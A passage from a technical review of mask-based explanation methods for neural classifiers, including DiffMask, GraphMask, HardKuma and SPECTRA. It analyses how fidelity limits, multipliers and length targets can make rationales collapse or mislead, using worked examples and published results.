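3. Compute the excess, D − ε, which is the gradient of the objective with respect to μ.
4. Add a small multiple of the excess to μ, and reset μ to zero if it has become negative.

With a limit of 0.5, a step size of 0.1 and a divergence of 0.9, μ rises from 1.00 to 1.04. If the divergence then drops to 0.3, μ falls to 1.02. The objective does not reward a divergence below the limit, so training tends to hide tokens until the divergence reaches the limit.

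GraphMask, developed by three of the four researchers behind DiffMask, has the same form of objective but hides connections in a graph instead of tokens. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking*, found that the multiplier needed its own optimiser and learning rate. They also found that it helped to add gates one layer at a time, starting from the top.

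A small coding choice can undo this mechanism. PyTorch Geometric, a software library for graph networks, includes a widely available version of GraphMask in *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.graphmask_explainer*. The code flips the sign of the multiplier's gradient so that an ordinary optimiser raises the multiplier when the loss exceeds the tolerance. But it appears to re-create the multiplier at its starting value in every epoch. If so, each update is lost before it can affect the loss, and the fidelity weight stays at about 1.01 throughout training. The penalty is then fixed again, and nothing enforces the tolerance.

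### How a mask can close before the multiplier has grown

In Example 1, one cue reduces the divergence from 0.60 to 0.05. Keeping it lowers the loss only if 0.55μ exceeds 1, so μ must be greater than 1.82. Suppose μ starts at 1, the limit is 0.1, and the gate is either open or closed. Let each training step change the gate's log-odds by 0.1 and μ by 0.01. These step sizes are invented, but common optimisers take steps of roughly constant size when the gradient is steady.

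| Step | μ | Chance that the cue's gate is open | Expected divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 95% | 0.08 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 91% | 0.10 |
| 30 | 1.16 | 50% | 0.33 |
| 60 | 1.46 | 5% | 0.57 |
| 96 | 1.82 | 0.1% | 0.60 |

The multiplier μ falls at first because the open mask satisfies the limit. By the time μ is large enough to protect the cue, the gate opens in only about one draw in 740, and the fidelity term can push it back toward open only on those draws. The multiplier keeps rising, which strengthens each correction, so the gate may recover if training lasts long enough and μ has no cap.

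Raising the multiplier μ can't open the gates in the "not good" example if they start closed. While the gate for "not" is open less than 35% of the time, showing "good" increases the expected divergence, so a larger μ pushes the gate for "good" closed more strongly.

Starting with a larger μ protects strong cues. At μ = 20, the penalty per token is 0.05, well below the cue's gain of 0.55. But the tokens in Example 2 gain only 0.03 each, so keeping them requires a μ above 33.

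This kind of collapse has happened in practice. *VISION DIFFMASK* (Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues, 2023) adapted DiffMask to the Vision Transformer, an image classifier that splits a picture into square patches and processes them much as BERT processes tokens. μ started at 20, the limit was 0.1, and the initial gates were set to hide about 30% of the image. With 14 votes per patch, each vote would keep a patch about 97.5% of the time, if all the votes are equally likely to keep it.

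When more of the image was hidden at the start, training reached local minima with the entire image masked. According to Nalmpantis and colleagues, the explainer could then learn neither the content of the images nor a useful replacement vector. The divergence could not fall, so training could only reduce the patch count. They call the first few epochs critical, and even with their best settings, some random starting points led to failed runs. For ImageNet, a larger and more varied image collection, they started from the explainer already converged on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

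Their account of the multiplier μ is puzzling because μ moves in the opposite direction to the one their objective implies. They write that when the mask hides too much, the optimiser slowly lowers μ to zero, after which a blank image is the obvious optimum. But μ should rise in this case, because the divergence is above the limit. They also describe the opposite failure, where the mask hides nothing and μ apparently grows until it overpowers the masking objective, although it should fall. Both movements are what would happen if the optimiser minimised the objective over μ instead of maximising it. Either the description is loose or the update ran in the wrong direction, so these failures are weak evidence about a correctly working multiplier. The blank local minimum is still plausible, since the gates only need to close faster than μ can grow.

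### What the limit allows

DiffMask measures divergence with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For original probabilities y and masked probabilities ŷ, it is

KL = Σ y · ln(y / ŷ)

where the sum runs over the classes. It is zero when the two outputs are identical, and it is large when the masked output gives a low probability to a class that the original output favoured. De Cao and colleagues allowed a divergence of 0.5 for sentiment and 1 for question answering.

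These limits are loose enough for the prediction to change. If a two-class output moves from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.6), the predicted class flips, but the KL divergence is only 0.8 · ln 2 + 0.2 · ln(1/3), or about 0.33. An uninformative output can also meet the limits, since replacing (0.9, 0.1) with (0.5, 0.5) gives a KL divergence of about 0.37.

Applied to the hypothetical film review, the limit gives this result:

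| Tokens kept | Probability of "positive" | KL divergence | Within 0.5? | Within 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 17 | 0.97 | 0.00 | yes | yes |
| the six-token rationale | 0.94 | 0.01 | yes | yes |
| "the" | 0.55 | 0.47 | yes | no |
| none | 0.52 | 0.52 | no | no |

At a limit of 0.5, the blank mask narrowly fails, but the single word "the" passes. Since shorter valid rationales score better under the objective, "the" beats the good six-token rationale. A limit of 0.1 excludes "the" and keeps the six-token rationale valid.

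A tighter limit protects more predictions. The cheapest way to flip a prediction is to make the top two classes equally likely and then tip the balance slightly. For a given probability of the top class, this costs least when the runner-up has all the remaining probability, so the two-class case gives a bound for any number of classes:

| KL limit | Original top-class probability above which the class cannot flip |
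|---|---|
| 0.03 | 62% |
| 0.1 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 95% |
| 1 | none, since any prediction can flip |

The sentiment model that De Cao and colleagues explained has five classes, which in general puts a uniform output further from the original. But an original output of (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05) is only about 0.45 from uniform. For question answering, the output is spread over all possible positions of the answer in a passage, so a uniform output would usually exceed the limit. However, shifting the probabilities of two candidate positions from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.7) changes the output by about 0.79, which is within a limit of 1. These calculations show what the limits permit, but not how often such flips occurred in the experiments.

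### A limit on the average

The limit D ≤ ε is also weaker than it looks, because DiffMask sums μ · (D − ε) over the dataset with one multiplier μ shared by all inputs. GraphMask and Vision DiffMask do the same. An input below the limit therefore offsets one above it. If ε is 0.5, for example, nine inputs with a divergence of 0.1 and a tenth with 4.1 average exactly 0.5, so the multiplier does not change.

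For a dataset containing only Examples 1 and 2, the shortest valid rationales are:

| Limit | Tokens kept if each input must meet the limit | Tokens kept if only the average must |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 and 4 | 1 and 0 |
| 0.3 | 1 and 10 | 1 and 2 |
| 0.1 | 1 and 17 | 1 and 15 |

With a limit of 0.5 on the average divergence, keeping the cue in Example 1 is enough, because the average falls to 0.325 even if Example 2 is completely hidden. The optimal masks therefore keep that cue and nothing in Example 2, much as they did under a shared fixed penalty. Each token kept lowers divergence most in inputs with a few strong cues, so an average limit favors keeping tokens in those inputs, and inputs with spread-out evidence are again the first to collapse.

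Setting each negative excess to zero before averaging would stop this offsetting. The multiplier would then keep rising as long as any input exceeded the limit. But if the explainer could not produce a mask that met the limit for even one input, the multiplier would rise for the whole dataset and make the other rationales longer than necessary. A separate multiplier for each input avoids that, but it is harder to train when an amortised explainer is trained on each input only a few times.

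### What DiffMask did on BERT

De Cao and colleagues tested DiffMask on sentiment in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences from film reviews. DiffMask hid 46.3% of the input tokens, and the model's F1 score rose from 37.9% to 38.3%. More than half of the tokens remained, so the masks did not collapse in general. But an average can hide nearly empty rationales for individual sentences.

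The stable F1 score is only indirect evidence of fidelity, because it compares predictions with the true labels. A classifier that was right about 40 of 100 sentences before masking could be right about a different 40 afterwards, and its score would barely change. Measuring how often the predicted class stayed the same would be a more direct test.

SQuAD is a question-answering dataset in which a model marks the answer in a passage of text. On it, DiffMask masked over 95% in the higher layers, and the model kept over 90% of its predictions. The other predictions changed, as the loose limit permits.

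The small share left in the higher layers may be correct, since the model has probably located the answer by then. But it doesn't show that the model needed so little of the passage to find the answer. Schlichtkrull and colleagues describe a common failure of erasure search in question answering, where the explanation contains only the answer. Such an explanation can preserve the prediction perfectly while leaving out the question and the context that led the model to the answer.

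### Hindsight bias and the case for amortisation

A strict fidelity limit for every input would still leave the hindsight bias that De Cao and colleagues found in their digit-counting task. An exact search starts from the final answer and looks for a small input that also produces it. Because the answer stays the same, the fidelity term does not penalize the missing digits.

De Cao and colleagues address this through amortisation, using one set of probes for all sequences. A probe that reads an 8 early in the network has no access to the final count, so it can't determine whether that 8 is dispensable. Hiding most 8s would change the answer for some sequences and raise the divergence, so the safe rule is to keep all 8s and all 1s. On this task, DiffMask assigned importance to both digits and came closer to the known answer than the methods they compared it with.

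Schlichtkrull and colleagues measured the effect of amortisation on a graph version of the task. Each graph had a central node with 6 to 12 coloured edges, and a trained network decided whether more of them were colour x than colour y. The network was always right, so it must have counted the edges of both colours. Precision is the share of the edges kept by an explainer that were x or y, and recall is the share of all x and y edges that it kept.

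| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Exact erasure search | 100.0% | 16.7% |
| GNNExplainer, which optimises a mask for each graph | 100.0% | 16.8% |
| GraphMask, optimised for each graph | 96.7% | 26.2% |
| GraphMask, amortised | 98.8% | 100.0% |

The per-graph methods kept almost no irrelevant edges, but they missed most of the edges the network used. When x was more common, a single edge of that colour was enough to preserve the answer. When x was not more common, hiding every edge made both counts zero, so the network still gave the right answer. An empty explanation therefore solved the constrained problem perfectly, and tightening the limit could not have excluded it.

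Amortisation also mattered for a real question-answering network with three graph layers. Amortised GraphMask kept 27% of the edges, and accuracy fell from 59.0% to 58.6%. Removing a random quarter of the kept edges lowered it to 55.2%, so those edges did matter to the network's answers. Without amortisation, the explanations fitted to each input also preserved the output, but 91.0% of the kept edges were in the top layer and 0.4% in the bottom one. These explanations pointed to the wrong part of the network, since dropping the whole bottom layer lowered accuracy by about 26 percentage points, compared with 7 for the top layer.

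### When the replacement vector supplies the answer

The single-sentence variant of DiffMask, which hid every hidden state, shows another way to satisfy the limit without a real explanation. Replacement vectors fitted to one input can easily reproduce the model's output for that input, because a vector in the smaller BERT has 768 numbers and a five-class output has only five probabilities. The divergence is then near zero even with everything hidden, so the limit is met, the multiplier falls, and nothing stops the sparsity term from closing the gates. A stricter ε would not prevent this, since the blank mask already has almost no divergence.

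Sharing the replacement vector across a dataset makes this harder. The same vector would have to produce "positive" for one review and "negative" for another, which it cannot do without information from the visible tokens.

### What amortisation does not fix

A shared replacement vector can still supply the most common prediction. Suppose a two-class model predicts "negative" for 90% of inputs and "positive" for the rest, always with 95% confidence. If the vector makes a blank input look 95% negative, hiding everything gives a divergence of zero for each negative input and about 2.65 for each positive one. The average is 0.265, which is within a limit of 0.5, so the explainer can return a blank rationale for the entire dataset. A separate limit for each input would prevent blank rationales for the positive inputs, but the negative ones would still get them.

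An empty rationale could be right for some of those negative inputs if the model predicts "negative" by default and responds only to signs of the other class. If the model also relied on negative words, the empty rationale would be wrong, but the divergence would still be zero.

Amortisation doesn't change which mask has the lowest loss, either. In the edge-counting task, a single edge is still the sparsest valid explanation when x is more common. The amortised gates don't find it because each gate receives the colour of its edge and the two colours being compared, but not the final count. The protection therefore depends on the gates' inputs, and a gate with more information could reproduce the hindsight bias.

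Schlichtkrull and colleagues therefore restrict each gate to information that the network has when it computes the connection. They argue that access to later layers makes an explainer vulnerable to hindsight bias. DiffMask doesn't follow this rule when it masks input tokens using votes from higher layers. Hidden states in those layers may already contain the answer, so a probe could learn to keep the tokens that match it. Votes from the lowest layers are the least exposed to this problem. If the mask shrinks sharply when the top-layer votes are added, it could mean that the model no longer uses the removed tokens, or that the probes are relying on the answer in the hidden states.

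Software can also drop amortisation without an obvious sign. The PyTorch Geometric code trains its gates on the same graph it then explains, so although the gates share weights across that graph's edges, they don't have to work for other graphs. Schlichtkrull and colleagues' results for per-graph optimisation are therefore a reason for caution with this version, although they did not test it. The code also opens every gate whose value is above the midpoint between the smallest and largest values. Unless all values are equal, this keeps at least one edge in each group of gates, so a collapse could appear as a very short explanation instead of an empty one.

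An amortised explainer applies rules that worked on its training data. If "superb" could nearly always be hidden there because other praise accompanied it, the explainer may also hide the word in a review where it is the only praise. Optimising a mask for that review alone would be more likely to detect the word's importance. Amortisation reduces overfitting to one answer but can cause errors on unusual inputs, and a limit on average fidelity loss can leave those errors uncorrected.

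### Results on images and the gap for current language models

Nalmpantis and colleagues also tested their successful runs on a counting task. They trained a Vision Transformer to count red patches on a three-by-three grid, which it did without error. A faithful explanation should keep either the red patches or all the others, since the grid always has nine patches and either set is enough to work out the count. They report that Vision DiffMask was the only one of four methods that did so consistently, but they show only example images and give no score.

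The Vision DiffMask paper tested explanation methods on CIFAR-10 by removing parts of each image in order of importance and measuring the area under the accuracy curve. When the least important parts were removed first, Vision DiffMask retained the most accuracy, scoring 21.8, compared with 14.7 to 17.8 for the other methods, so it was good at finding what the classifier could do without. When the most important parts were removed first, a lower score was better, and its 12.9 was worse than the best method's 9.8. The paper attributes this to masks that divide an image into relevant and irrelevant areas without ranking the patches inside each.

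The evidence for fidelity-constrained token masks comes mostly from BERT and other models of its period. *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (De Cao, Schmid and colleagues, 2022) applies the technique to the hidden representations of language models instead of their input tokens. A non-exhaustive search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no test of such token masks on current language models.

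The older results may not carry over to models that generate long answers. The fidelity term would have to cover an output distribution for every token, and averaging over tokens creates the same problem as averaging over inputs. If the first token of a 200-token answer changes from "yes" to "no" with a divergence of 5 and the other distributions stay the same, the average divergence is only 0.025.

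Masks of this type are still used to compress language models. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses them to select which attention and feed-forward components to keep. It reverses DiffMask's arrangement by limiting how much of the model may remain and minimising the language-modelling loss within that limit.

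## Does setting a target length prevent collapse?

A target length prevents an empty rationale only if the objective penalises masks that keep too few tokens, and several common methods penalise only masks that keep too many. A rationale of the target length can still consist of the wrong tokens.

In the table below, K is the share of the input that the mask keeps, T is the target share, and θᵢ is the probability that the explainer keeps token i. A soft limit adds to the loss when a mask breaks it, while a strict limit excludes such masks.

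| Method | Rule | Ceiling | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded penalty | add λ · max(0, K − T) | soft | none |
| Hard budget | require K ≤ T | strict | none |
| Two-sided penalty | add λ times the gap between K and T | soft | soft |
| KL prior | add β · Σ KL(θᵢ, T) | soft | soft, and only for undecided masks |
| Lagrangian target rate | add μ · (K − T), with μ of either sign | on average | on average |
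| Top-k | keep the k tokens with the highest scores | strict | strict |
| Fixed area | add λ · ‖sort(m) − t‖², where t is a template | soft | soft |
| Area band | penalise K below a and above b | soft | soft, but another term can cancel it |

### Ceilings without a floor

The thresholded penalty is an ordinary length penalty that switches off once the mask is short enough. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, compared it with a KL prior on jointly trained rationalisers that select whole sentences. They sampled masks from the trained selectors and measured the average share of sentences kept:

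| Dataset | Target | Thresholded penalty | KL prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (fact checking) | 20% | 17% | 21% |
| Movies (film reviews) | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 25% | 11% | 26% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 20% | 4% | 22% |

A BoolQ text had at most 25 sentences in this experiment, so the thresholded penalty kept about one sentence where the target allowed five.

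The shortfall is surprising at first because a sentence incurs no penalty below the threshold, so by the survival rule any sentence with a positive gain should stay. The experiment does not isolate the cause, but three mechanisms could contribute.

Random sampling can partly explain why the selector keeps less than the target. Suppose it keeps each of 25 sentences with probability 0.2, which meets the target of five on average. About 38% of draws still contain more than five sentences and are penalized, while shorter draws get no offsetting reward. A keep probability below 0.2 can therefore lower the loss. But at 0.1, only about 3% of draws exceed five sentences, so there is little penalty left to avoid, and sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain a selector that keeps only 4%.

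Training can also overshoot the target length. While the mask is too long, the penalty pushes every gate towards closed, which may close the gates on some useful sentences along with the useless ones. Once the mask is shorter than the target, the penalty no longer has any effect, so only the prediction loss can reopen a gate. By then, a jointly trained predictor may have learned to predict without that gate's sentence.

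On BoolQ, the prediction loss probably gave the selector little incentive to unmask text it had hidden. The predictor always sees the question, and a model that also read the whole passage reached an F1 score of only 65.6. A model trained on the sentences that human annotators had marked scored 85.9, so the passages contained useful evidence that the other models had not learned to use.

These nearly empty masks do not affect the scores that Paranjape and colleagues report for the task, because at test time the team ignored the sampled masks and took the top-scoring 20% of sentences on BoolQ. A user who looked only at the test results would not notice the collapse.

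The threshold also has to stay fixed. When Paranjape and colleagues let training adjust the threshold, the explainer kept 98% to 99% of the sentences, because raising the threshold removes the penalty as effectively as shortening the mask.

A hard budget replaces the penalty with a limit that no mask can exceed. SPECTRA, the rationaliser that Guerreiro and Martins developed, gives each token a score sᵢ and then solves

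maximise Σ sᵢmᵢ + Σ rᵢmᵢmᵢ₊₁ − ½ Σ mᵢ², subject to Σ mᵢ ≤ B and 0 ≤ mᵢ ≤ 1

The second sum rewards keeping neighbouring tokens together, and the squared term makes the solution change gradually with the scores, so that gradients can pass through it. If the neighbour rewards rᵢ are zero, the solution is simple:

mᵢ = sᵢ − τ, clipped to the range 0 to 1

τ is zero when the mask is within the budget, and otherwise it is just large enough to bring the mask's total down to the budget. With B = 2 and scores of 1.5, 1.2, 0.9 and −0.3, the first three mask values would total 2.9 after clipping if τ were zero. Setting τ to 0.53 reduces them to 0.97, 0.67 and 0.37, which add up to about 2. But if all four scores are negative, every mask value is zero, which still satisfies the budget because SPECTRA sets only an upper limit.

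Unlike a length penalty, an upper limit of B tokens does not reward a mask for being shorter than B, so a useful token does not have to outweigh a penalty. SPECTRA also avoids sampling noise because it draws no random masks. Its token-level F1 against human rationales on beer reviews stayed between 0.56 and 0.68 across five random seeds. Guerreiro and Martins leave SPECTRA out of a comparison of average rationale sizes, so that comparison does not show how much of the budget SPECTRA used.

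Hard budgets also work with frozen models. *SSplain* (Sunger, Imbiriba and colleagues, 2025) explains a classifier that detects an eye disease in premature infants from images of the retina. Its constraint limits the number of nonzero mask entries to half the number of nonzero pixels. The algorithm alternates between improving the mask by gradient descent and making a copy that keeps only the highest entries, up to the limit. The next gradient step pulls the mask towards that copy. A blank mask also satisfies this constraint, but the classification loss discourages it, and the starting mask is far from blank because it copies the brightness of the image.

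### Penalties on both sides of the target

The simplest way to add a floor is to penalise selections that are shorter than the target as well as those that are longer. *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021) does this for cases at the European Court of Human Rights. Its model is trained jointly to select paragraphs from the facts of a case and to predict which articles of the human rights convention the applicants say a state violated. The penalty is λ times the absolute difference between the target share, T, and the share of paragraphs kept.

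With a target of 30%, the models trained without annotated rationales kept 31.4% to 31.7% on average. Because the penalty applies to each case separately, a long rationale in one case cannot make up for an empty one in another. But the penalty only discourages short rationales, and here it was weak. Chalkidis and colleagues set λ to 0.1, so a blank mask adds only 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 to the loss. The models still stayed close to the target, which suggests that the prediction loss did not push strongly toward longer or shorter rationales.

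Meeting the target did not ensure a good selection. The basic version scored 43.1 for agreement with the paragraphs that the court's own decisions cite, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points across five runs. A random selection scored 30.2.

The KL prior works on probabilities instead of on the mask itself. For each sentence, the penalty is

KL = θ · ln(θ / T) + (1 − θ) · ln((1 − θ) / (1 − T))

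This penalty is zero when θ equals T and positive otherwise. Unlike the thresholded penalty, it pushes θ back up when θ falls below T, even if the sentence is hidden in every draw. That fits the results in the table, where the average share stayed within two percentage points of the target on all five datasets.

However, an average probability of 20% is different from a rationale that contains the most important 20% of the text. For 25 sentences and T = 0.2, the penalty is:

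| Keep probabilities | Expected number kept | Total KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for every sentence | 5 | 0 |
| 0.04 for every sentence | 1 | 2.8 |
| 0 for every sentence | 0 | 5.6 |
| 1 for five sentences, 0 for the rest | 5 | 12.5 |

The prior prevents collapse by keeping the selector undecided. A selector that keeps each sentence with probability T, the target, has no penalty. One that keeps five sentences with certainty and hides the rest has more than twice the penalty of one that hides everything. Among masks with no randomness left, the prior acts as a length penalty, adding ln((1 − T) / T) for each sentence kept, or 1.39 at a target of 20%. Paranjape and colleagues set the penalty's weight, β, to 1. At that weight, keeping one sentence with certainty adds more to the total loss than it can remove, because a two-class predictor that starts from an even guess can lower its prediction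 loss by at most 0.69.

The spread of the sampled masks is some evidence that this happened. If a selector keeps each of 36 sentences with probability 0.4, the number kept has a standard deviation of 2.9. Paranjape and colleagues report a spread of 3.02 for film reviews, which had up to 36 sentences and a target of 40%. The same calculation gives 2.0 for BoolQ and 1.68 for MultiRC, and they report 1.91 and 1.67. However, they label their figures variances, and if that is right, the selectors' choices were considerably less random than coin flips.

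The probabilities still carried some information. When the researchers took the top-scoring share of sentences, those chosen with the KL prior matched human rationales better than those chosen with the thresholded penalty on all five datasets. On BoolQ, for example, the KL prior had an F1 score, based on overlapping passages, of 16.5, compared with 14.3 for the thresholded penalty. The ranking of the sentences is therefore a better guide for users of this method than a mask drawn from the probabilities.

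### A target for the average

Bastings and colleagues set a target rate with a Lagrangian multiplier. Their system is known as HardKuma, after the distribution from which it draws mask values. It trains on

prediction loss + μ · (R − T)

where R is the expected share of tokens with a nonzero mask value. The multiplier μ works like DiffMask's, except that it applies to length and can go below zero. A negative μ turns the length penalty into a reward for keeping tokens, which is what gives the method a floor. An implementation that stops μ at zero would have only a ceiling.

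Bastings and colleagues report that, on beer reviews, the system extracted exactly the share of text they had specified, which was 13% for appearance and 7% each for smell and palate. In a second experiment, the mask selected links between the words of two sentences. The target was 10% of the links, and the mask selected 8.5% of them.

Guerreiro and Martins later trained HardKuma with five random seeds on each of five datasets, after tuning it carefully. The results on two of them were:

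| Dataset | Share kept: mean (range) | Agreement with human rationales: mean (range) |
|---|---|---|
| BeerAdvocate (beer reviews) | 8% (0% to 17%) | 0.37 (0.00 to 0.90) |
| Hotels (hotel reviews) | 9% (7% to 12%) | 0.52 (0.37 to 0.57) |

On beer reviews, at least one seed produced empty rationales while another kept 17% of the text, even though the mean of 8% looks like a normal short rationale. The best seed's rationales matched human annotations far better than SPECTRA's did. A single training run could have produced either result.

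The collapse was hard to detect from prediction error. On the same beer reviews, the mean squared error ranged only from 0.016 to 0.020 across the five seeds, with ratings scaled between 0 and 1. The run with empty rationales therefore had an error of at most 0.020, even though its predictor saw no text and could do no better than learn a typical rating.

A system with a target rate may still produce empty rationales because the multiplier failed to correct the length in time. Another possible cause is how HardKuma turns probabilities into a final rationale. During training, the target applies to the expected share of visible tokens, but at test time each token is hidden, fully visible or partly visible, whichever is most likely. If every token has a 10% chance of being visible, the expected share is 10%, which meets a 10% target. But each token is still most likely to be hidden, so the final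 rationale is empty. Guerreiro and Martins do not say whether this caused their empty runs, but it is easy to check by comparing the expected share with the share that remains in the final rationales.

The target also applies to the dataset as a whole, as DiffMask's fidelity limit does. A 10% target can therefore be met if half of the reviews keep 20% of their text and the other half keep nothing.

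### Exact lengths

Top-k selection avoids both problems by keeping the k tokens with the highest scores. A related rule keeps the unbroken span of k tokens with the highest total score. Both rules keep exactly k tokens from every input.

Researchers adopted these rules partly because it was hard to get rationales of a reasonable length from older systems. Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, and later Guerreiro and Martins, found that Lei and colleagues' system needed a laborious search for good settings and tended to select either the whole text or none of it. Variants with less noisy gradients had the same problems. Both groups therefore imposed a length when they extracted the final rationales.

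Imposing a length after training guarantees a rationale of k tokens, but it does not improve the scores. If training has pushed every score close to zero, the remaining differences may be noise, and top-k will still return k tokens. In the film review, a three-token rationale from such scores might be "in", "but" and "the". Top-k would then hide a collapse that a nearly empty mask would have made visible.

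Guerreiro and Martins found that results can vary widely even at a constant length. They trained the original version of Lei and colleagues' system with REINFORCE and kept 10% of each beer review. Agreement with human rationales ranged across seeds from 0.13 to 0.30 when they kept the top-scoring tokens, and from 0.18 to 0.42 when they kept the best span. When they kept a span of 15% of each hotel review, the classification score ranged from 0.34 to 0.72.

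For smooth image masks, fixing the area serves a similar purpose. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi introduced this approach in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019). The method sorts the mask values from highest to lowest and penalizes their squared distance from a template, which has ones for the target share and zeros for the rest. For a mask of ten values and a target of 30%, the template is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). An all-zero mask and a mask with six ones both have a squared distance of 3. A mask that dims everything to 0.3 has the right average but is still penalized, because its squared distance is 3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3² = 2.1.

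If its weight λ is large enough, the fixed-area term keeps the mask from shrinking below the target area as well as from exceeding it. The term applies to each image separately and does not depend on random draws. When the mask is blank, the term's gradient pushes the mask's highest values up. The drawback is that someone has to choose the area in advance.

### The area band

Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, replaced the fixed area with a minimum a and a maximum b. Their explainer is a network that predicts masks for a frozen image classifier. It sorts the mask values as before and adds up two shortfalls:

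B(m) = (1/n) Σ max(t_min,i − mᵢ, 0) + (1/n) Σ max(mᵢ − t_max,i, 0)

where n is the number of pixels. The template t_min has ones for the share a, and t_max has ones for the share b. The first sum is positive if the highest values do not fill the minimum area. The second is positive if mask values outside the maximum area are above zero.

On its own, B is a floor and a ceiling with free choice in between. But Stalder and colleagues also want masks to be as small as possible, so they add the mean of the mask, A(m), with the same weight. For an image with one label, and with a = 10% and b = 60% as invented limits, the two terms are:

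| Mask | Mean, A | Band, B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| blank | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10% fully visible | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 40% fully visible | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 80% fully visible | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| everything dimmed to 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The blank mask and the mask at the minimum area have the same total, because below the minimum each visible pixel reduces B by exactly as much as it increases A. The minimum therefore only cancels the length penalty. As under a thresholded penalty, the explainer can show the first 10% of the image without increasing the total, but the objective does not reward it for doing so.

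For images with several labels, the floor (B) can be weaker than the length penalty (A), because the loss averages B over the labels while A measures the combined mask. With two labels whose masks do not overlap, keeping 10% of the image for each gives a total penalty of 0.20, while keeping nothing gives 0.10. A third term, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels in the mask, also slightly favours a blank mask because a blank mask has no edges.

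The method does not necessarily collapse in practice, because the classification loss and a separate term on the hidden part of the image both still favour showing the object. But a user who relies on the minimum area to prevent collapse should give B a larger weight than A. If B had twice the weight of A, the blank mask in the table would have a total of 0.20 and the minimum mask 0.10.

### What carries over to a frozen model

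Bastings, Paranjape, Chalkidis, Guerreiro and their colleagues measured the collapse rates in jointly trained models, all published before 2025. Their studies show what can happen when gradient training includes a length target, but the percentages don't estimate how often post hoc explainers collapse.

The properties of the formulas do carry over, because they don't depend on whether the predictor is learning. In either setting, a thresholded penalty doesn't push the mask to grow when it is below the threshold. A budget of at most B tokens allows an empty mask, and a target for the average length allows empty masks on individual inputs. The mismatch between expected and final masks also carries over to any explainer that trains with random gates and then rounds them.

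The pull back from an empty mask differs in strength between a jointly trained predictor and a frozen model. A jointly trained predictor that rarely receives a sentence has little chance to learn how to use it, so showing the sentence again helps little at first, and an empty rationale becomes more stable as training goes on. A frozen model can already use every token. If its output on a blank input is far from its original output, showing the evidence helps as much at the end of training as it did at the start. This suggests that a thresholded penalty should undershoot less with a frozen model, at least while the gates still open often enough to pass on a gradient.

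Freezing the predictor also has a drawback, because a frozen model has not adapted to fragments as a jointly trained one does, and it may react unpredictably to a text with 80% of its tokens missing. If no short selection reproduces the model's output, a target of 20% forces the explainer to return a rationale that fails to reproduce it. Paranjape and colleagues suggest setting the target to the share of text that human annotators mark. That is reasonable for a system meant to produce human-like rationales, but a target for explaining a trained model needs a different justification, because the length of a human rationale is weak evidence of how much of the text the model used.

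Even with length control, masks can keep most of the input. In a post hoc case from 2026, Berman and colleagues adapted the area band to tokens for their frozen DNA classifier, with a weight of 1 on every term. The masks did not collapse, and their values averaged 0.73, with 67% above one half. A sequence had about 250 tokens, so a rounded mask kept roughly 168 of them, typically in three or four blocks.

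Yet rounding the masks lowered accuracy from 98.39% to 76.42% for superkingdom, as described earlier, and from 95.51% to 52.6% for phylum, the next level down. The averages support the explanation that faint tokens had been supplying information. Even if every token above one half had a mask value of exactly 1, the remaining third would have to average about 0.17 to give an overall mean of 0.73. When Berman and colleagues inverted the rounded masks to show only the tokens that rounding had hidden, superkingdom accuracy was still 44.85%, well above the 25% expected from guessing among four groups.

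A rationale can therefore be long enough by any reasonable target and still leave out much of what the model used. The experiment provides less evidence about whether the floor works. The average was 0.73, so a small minimum area would rarely have had an effect, and the paper reports no comparison without the band.

### One length for every input

The main objection to all these methods is that inputs differ in how much evidence they contain. If the inputs in the first two constructed examples each have 20 tokens, a target of 25% keeps five tokens in both. The rationale for Example 1 is then too long, because one token is the cue and the other four are padding. The rationale for Example 2 is too short, because all 20 tokens contribute equally and keeping only five leaves a divergence of 0.45 out of 0.60.

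Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, choose a length for each input instead. Their method explains a model that is already trained, and it starts from any method that gives each token an importance score. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Rank the tokens by score.
2. Hide the top token, then the top two, and so on up to a limit of N tokens.
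3. Each time, measure how far the model's output moves from the original output.
4. Choose the number of tokens k whose removal changes the output most.

The rationale's length in tokens, k, is the value between 1 and N that maximises Δ( f(x), f(x without the top k tokens) ), where Δ measures the difference between two output distributions. This objective has no length penalty that could cause a collapse.

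Testing one token at a time requires one run of the model per token. Moving in steps of 2% of the text made the search about seven times faster on long documents, with comparable results.

Chrysostomou and Aletras tested the method on four classification datasets, using the usual fixed length as the limit N. Rationales became shorter on average:

| Dataset | Fixed length | Average chosen length |
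|---|---|---|
| SST (film review sentences) | 20% | 16% |
| AG News (news topics) | 20% | 16% |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 20% | 15% |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 10% | 7% |

The shorter rationales usually preserved the prediction somewhat less well on their own. Their sufficiency scores, where higher is better, were typically 0.7 to 1.0 times those of the fixed-length rationales. Comprehensiveness often improved, by up to 1.5 times for continuous passages in Evidence Inference, but it fell in several SST tests.

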